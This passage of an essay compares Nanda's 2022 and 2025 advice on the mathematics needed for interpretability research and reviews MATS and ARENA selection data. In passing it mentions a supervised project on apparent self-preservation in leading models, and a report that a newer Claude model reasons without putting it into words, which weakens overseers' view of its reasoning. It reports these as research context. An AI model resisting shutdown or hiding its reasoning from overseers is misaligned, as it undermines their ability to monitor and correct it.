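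One learner's account suggests that the step is difficult but manageable. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes replicating Nanda's results with a friend at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers. They had just finished most of the exercises from ARENA, a London bootcamp in AI safety engineering, which offers the replication as an optional track. Balcells found it "a step up in difficulty" for several reasons, so the mathematics may be only part of the explanation. The pair could also follow a published paper, which specified the transform to use.

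Researchers working on a new problem have nobody to tell them that, and they can follow the rule about going back only if they notice the gap. With modular addition, a beginner who had never heard of Fourier could still have seen the repeating patterns, described them to someone and asked what to do. With S₅, Nanda knew he was stuck but not what he was missing, and he needed people who knew more of the relevant mathematics to tell him.

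Modular multiplication was harder still, because researchers had an answer that looked complete. Earlier studies applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that had learned to multiply and found every frequency present, which suggested that the networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the transform, which suits addition but not multiplication. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies matter and the clock algorithm reappears.

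Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication into addition. On a dial with seven numbers, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply them, add the exponents to get 5, then look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 more than 7. The addition takes place on a smaller dial with six positions, one for each exponent.

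Someone who knew group theory well could have suspected this in 2023. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication, and Chughtai and colleagues had proposed an algorithm for any finite group. Nanda had also told The Inside View that his own algorithm covered multiplication. Yet specialists who already knew Fourier analysis used the wrong version of it, and their plots gave them no obvious reason to learn more.

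Nanda advises people who remain confused by a paper to ask someone, and to email its authors if necessary. He got past S₅ by asking representation theorists at a party, but a career-changer working alone is less likely to meet any. The guides could have helped such readers with half a page on how to recognise when a subject might apply. For example, patterns that repeat suggest Fourier analysis, and operations that combine and undo one another suggest group theory. Learning these signs takes minutes, and the learner can leave the subjects themselves until a project needs them.

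## The 2025 revision and what other training programmes ask, up to 2026

In September 2025, Nanda published a new guide for people who want to become researchers in the field. By then, newcomers without an expert to ask could ask a language model, and he expected them to. He also set a deadline for learning the basics and had changed his mind about which research newcomers should do.

### The new list

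Nanda now writes that "Linear Algebra is King". He says newcomers need to think fluently in vectors and matrices, and he considers linear algebra by far the most valuable general mathematics for interpretability or any machine learning research. He lists the remaining topics in one line and tells readers not to bother with other areas of mathematics except for fun.

| | 2022 list | 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
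| Bases and changes of basis | Core | Essential |
| SVD | Bonus | Learners should understand it and why it works |
| Low-rank and full-rank matrices | Not listed | Learners should know how they differ |
| Orthogonal matrices, eigenvalues | Bonus | Not mentioned |
| Probability | Basics, with named topics | Basics |
| Calculus | Gradients, chain rule, backpropagation | Vector calculus |
| Information theory, optimization | Not listed | Minor topics |
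| Where to learn linear algebra | 3Blue1Brown or *Linear Algebra Done Right* | 3Blue1Brown |
| Time limit | None | One month for all the basics |

Nanda gives SVD, changes of basis and rank as examples of what to check, so he may not think eigenvalues are useless. By dropping the textbook, he also settles whether linear algebra should take a few days or a term.

He doesn't explain why he added information theory and optimization, but it is easy to see uses for both. Information theory supplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the earlier two-token example, switching off a neuron lowered the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The divergence between the old and new predictions is

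0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.73) + 0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.27) = 0.07

It would be 0 if the neuron made no difference. Unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on which token was correct, so a researcher can use it on text with no right answer. Someone who knows a little optimization, the study of how training searches for good weights, can follow the suspicion that Adam causes the extreme coordinates in the residual stream.

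Nanda's month is about 200 working hours, which part-timers can spread out. That is twice his highest guess for the four steps of the December 2022 guide, though that guess was not a limit. The month also has to cover more, because learners write a transformer, learn four interpretability techniques well enough to code them, become proficient with a software library and read at least one paper closely. This probably leaves about a week for mathematics.

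After the month, learners start two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, whether or not they feel ready. Nanda had seen people, especially academics, spend months reading papers before they wrote any code. He still lets learners go back for what they missed, and says they can pause a project for half a day to pick up background knowledge. Half a day is enough to revise SVD, but would be barely enough for a first look at Fourier analysis and far too little for representation theory.

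### Language models as tutors

The 2022 list had no tests for its mathematics. In 2025 Nanda advised learners to make their own by giving a language model the full text of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and asking for exercises. A good exercise might be to work out how many independent directions a GPT-2 head has to ignore. He also advised them to explain ideas such as changing basis in their own words and ask the model what they got wrong.

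Language models tend to flatter the person asking. Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation and that it seems wrong, so that agreeing with the user means criticising it. To catch factual errors, he suggests asking two models and having one assess the other's answer. He thinks a point that appears in both answers is probably not invented, though models trained on similar text could share a mistake.

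He admits that he often doesn't check a model's account of a paper. This is riskier for a beginner than for an expert, because a beginner may not notice when an answer is odd. Linear algebra is easy to check, though. A learner who isn't sure about a model's explanation of SVD can use NumPy to split a small matrix into its three factors, then multiply them together and see whether the product matches the original.

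Nanda is stricter about code. Learners working through a tutorial may ask a model for help but shouldn't paste in its answers, because the aim is to learn rather than to finish. Once they are doing research, he thinks it is a mistake not to use models heavily for programming. He expected this part of the guide to go out of date quickly, and stronger models have since replaced the ones he recommended.

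A tutor that knows many branches of mathematics could also have helped Nanda with S₅. A beginner can now describe a repeating pattern to a language model, and it will probably mention Fourier transforms. This works less well when the beginner doesn't notice a gap in their knowledge, as with modular multiplication, where the wrong transform gave a plausible result.

### Research that needs less mathematics

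Nanda now lists toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, and gives his own work on grokking as the example. He thinks researchers have established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and doubts that more detailed findings would carry over to real models. The complaint that his list omitted Fourier analysis and group theory is therefore much weaker. Beginners who follow his new advice are unlikely to need either subject, because he no longer recommends the problems that use them.

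Nanda turned to practical work because he thinks the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model is "basically doomed". He thinks models have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of minor heuristics that matter less and less. He now tells researchers to try simple, obvious methods first.

One of his exercises shows how little calculation such methods can take. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small, and averages the activations at a middle layer for each set. The difference between the averages is a "steering vector", which the learner adds to the residual stream while GPT-2 writes:

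new activation = old activation + c × (happy average − sad average)

The learner tries several values of c, and a language model rates how happy the results sound. The arithmetic is school-level. The learner needs linear algebra to understand why the method should work, because it assumes that the model being studied represents happiness roughly as a direction.

Linear probes are nearly as simple. A probe takes the dot product of an activation with a set of learned weights to predict, for example, whether a user is trying to make a bioweapon. Nanda describes probes as a highly competitive way to monitor for such things with little compute, and finds it a little embarrassing that the technique is a decade old. Some projects don't examine the model's internals at all. One that he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, began with simple methods of this kind and needed no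 others. MATS still described his approach as pragmatic when it advertised his summer 2026 stream (the group a mentor supervises).

Practical research does need more statistics. Nanda wants people to compare a new method with strong alternatives, to tune the alternatives as carefully as their own method, and to use large enough samples. Suppose a probe gets 85 of 100 examples right and a simple prompt gets 80 of another 100. The difference is 5 percentage points, but its standard error is about 5.4, so it could easily be chance. Someone dissecting a single attention head could put off learning the central limit theorem, but it is useful from the first week of this kind of work. On this topic, Nanda's list has only "basic probability", and I would introduce statistics earlier than he does, since he brings it up much later, in his advice on full projects.

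Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. If this trend continues, researchers will learn less from reading what a model writes and will have to inspect its activations more. Newcomers who skipped linear algebra because prompting seemed to be enough would then be poorly prepared.

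Nanda tells beginners to avoid highly technical papers, such as *Sparse Feature Circuits*, for their first projects. A reader of the guide wondered why people try to build on methods they lack the prerequisites to understand. The reader suggested that overconfidence sometimes pays off and that the most ambitious papers attract the most attention, but found neither explanation satisfying and asked for others. Nanda's advice may be part of the answer, because people who have learned to start before they feel ready, and to look things up when they get stuck, can't easily tell whether a paper needs half a day of background or a term of study.

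### What the programmes ask for

Even within interpretability, MATS mentors differ in what they say about mathematics. In *AI Interpretability*, an undated MATS page for applicants, Nanda calls it a "common misconception" that applicants need to be strong mathematicians. He says mathematics certainly helps, but that he has accepted people with a weak background who "picked up enough to get by". Nina Panickssery, a researcher at Anthropic, asks for Python, PyTorch and some experience of interpreting language models, and doesn't mention mathematics.

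Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asks for the most mathematics. He judges whether applicants have a good grasp of the relevant mathematics, which may include advanced topics not yet widely used in interpretability but that might be. He was mainly looking for people to improve the field's methods. One of his suggested projects is to study a transformer with simplified MLP layers, whose whole computation can be written as an exact formula, and work out what role each feature plays in that formula. Someone who knew only the 2022 list would struggle with this project.

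Sharkey was also open to projects on singular learning theory, which draws on algebraic geometry to explain how models learn. But he claimed no expertise in it and warned that such a project with him would be high risk. He and Nanda are answering somewhat different questions, since Nanda lists the mathematics that current work uses, while Sharkey also wants people who might bring in something new.

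Nanda selects applicants through a research task and sets no mathematics exam. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him what they found. They can study for as long as they like beforehand. About 32 applicants then join a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight continue to 12 weeks in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers for the following round.

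Some people learn the mathematics after joining a training programme. MATS records that participants in its winter 2023 programme organised their own study groups on linear algebra.

ARENA, whose exercises Nanda recommends, asks for some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and sends out preparatory exercises. But it selects people mainly for commitment to AI safety and technical aptitude, especially in Python, using a coding test and interviews. Its 2026 course began with an optional week on neural networks, including backpropagation and optimisation. It then spent one week on transformers and interpretability, followed by weeks on reinforcement learning, testing language models and a final project.

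### How participants did

ARENA ran the course twice in 2026 and had participants rate themselves out of 10 before and after.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Holding or pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
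| PyTorch | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |

Participants in the winter course told ARENA that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken them 3.2 weeks on average, so a week of good teaching seems to speed up learning considerably, at least in their opinion. It would be rash to expect the same progress from a week alone with the exercises. One participant in the summer course thought its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

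The summer group had more doctorates and gained slightly less confidence in interpretability. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people need a long academic preparation, because ARENA had added material between the two courses, many of the doctoral students came from fields such as epidemiology and particle physics, and highly trained people may rate themselves more harshly. None of these ratings measures mathematics. Job outcomes don't settle the question either, because the six summer participants with confirmed full-time positions in AI safety had all secured them before the course began.

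Nanda's mentoring results are more impressive because they include published research. In August 2025 Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and had supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one group of eight, five had arrived with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

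These people had little experience of the field, but they may have known a lot of mathematics. The five could include a theoretical physicist, for example. They had also passed two rounds of selection, and each pair met Nanda for an hour and a half every week. Nanda says that some of the people he accepted were weak in mathematics, which shows that it can be done, but he doesn't say how many there were or how their papers compared with the others'.

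MATS (2026) has examined its selection process more systematically. For the summer 2026 programme, a language model graded applicants on several skills, and MATS combined the grades into an overall score. Mathematics made up 20% of the technical part, which made up 35% of the overall score, so mathematics counted for 7% of the overall score.

The interpretability mentors seem to have cared about mathematics far more than that. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers eight interpretability streams, excluding Nanda's, which together ranked 41 of their 604 applicants as people they might take. Among applicants with complete scores, mathematics was the strongest predictor of being ranked, with a coefficient of 1.16 against 0.81 for research skills. An applicant one standard deviation stronger in mathematics than an otherwise equal applicant had about 3.2 times (e^1.16) the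 odds of being ranked, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 14%. For streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, mathematics made almost no difference.

With at most 41 successes and five predictors, the exact coefficients could be quite inaccurate, but the gap between interpretability and the other area is large enough to take seriously. A newcomer might know enough mathematics to do useful research and still lose a place to someone who knows more.

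It is unclear whether the mentors are right to favour mathematics. MATS found that applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated their work. The same could be true of mathematics. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares a wider set of information from applications with mentors' ratings in three earlier cohorts. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, but it did not include a separate measure of mathematics.

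Nanda's choices also differ from the general score. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 of 23 people he had trained fell below the main programme's cut-off, and a mentor ranked eight of the 14 anyway. That mentor may have been Nanda, so this is better evidence of his preferences than of how well the trainees did.

A fair test would compare how much mathematics people knew when they started with the quality of their research, allowing for their programming and earlier experience. MATS gave its summer 2026 applicants a separate mathematics score, but as of May mentors had not yet rated those admitted. The ratings will cover only people who were good enough to be admitted, so they will be weak evidence about the career-changers for whom Nanda and Smith wrote.
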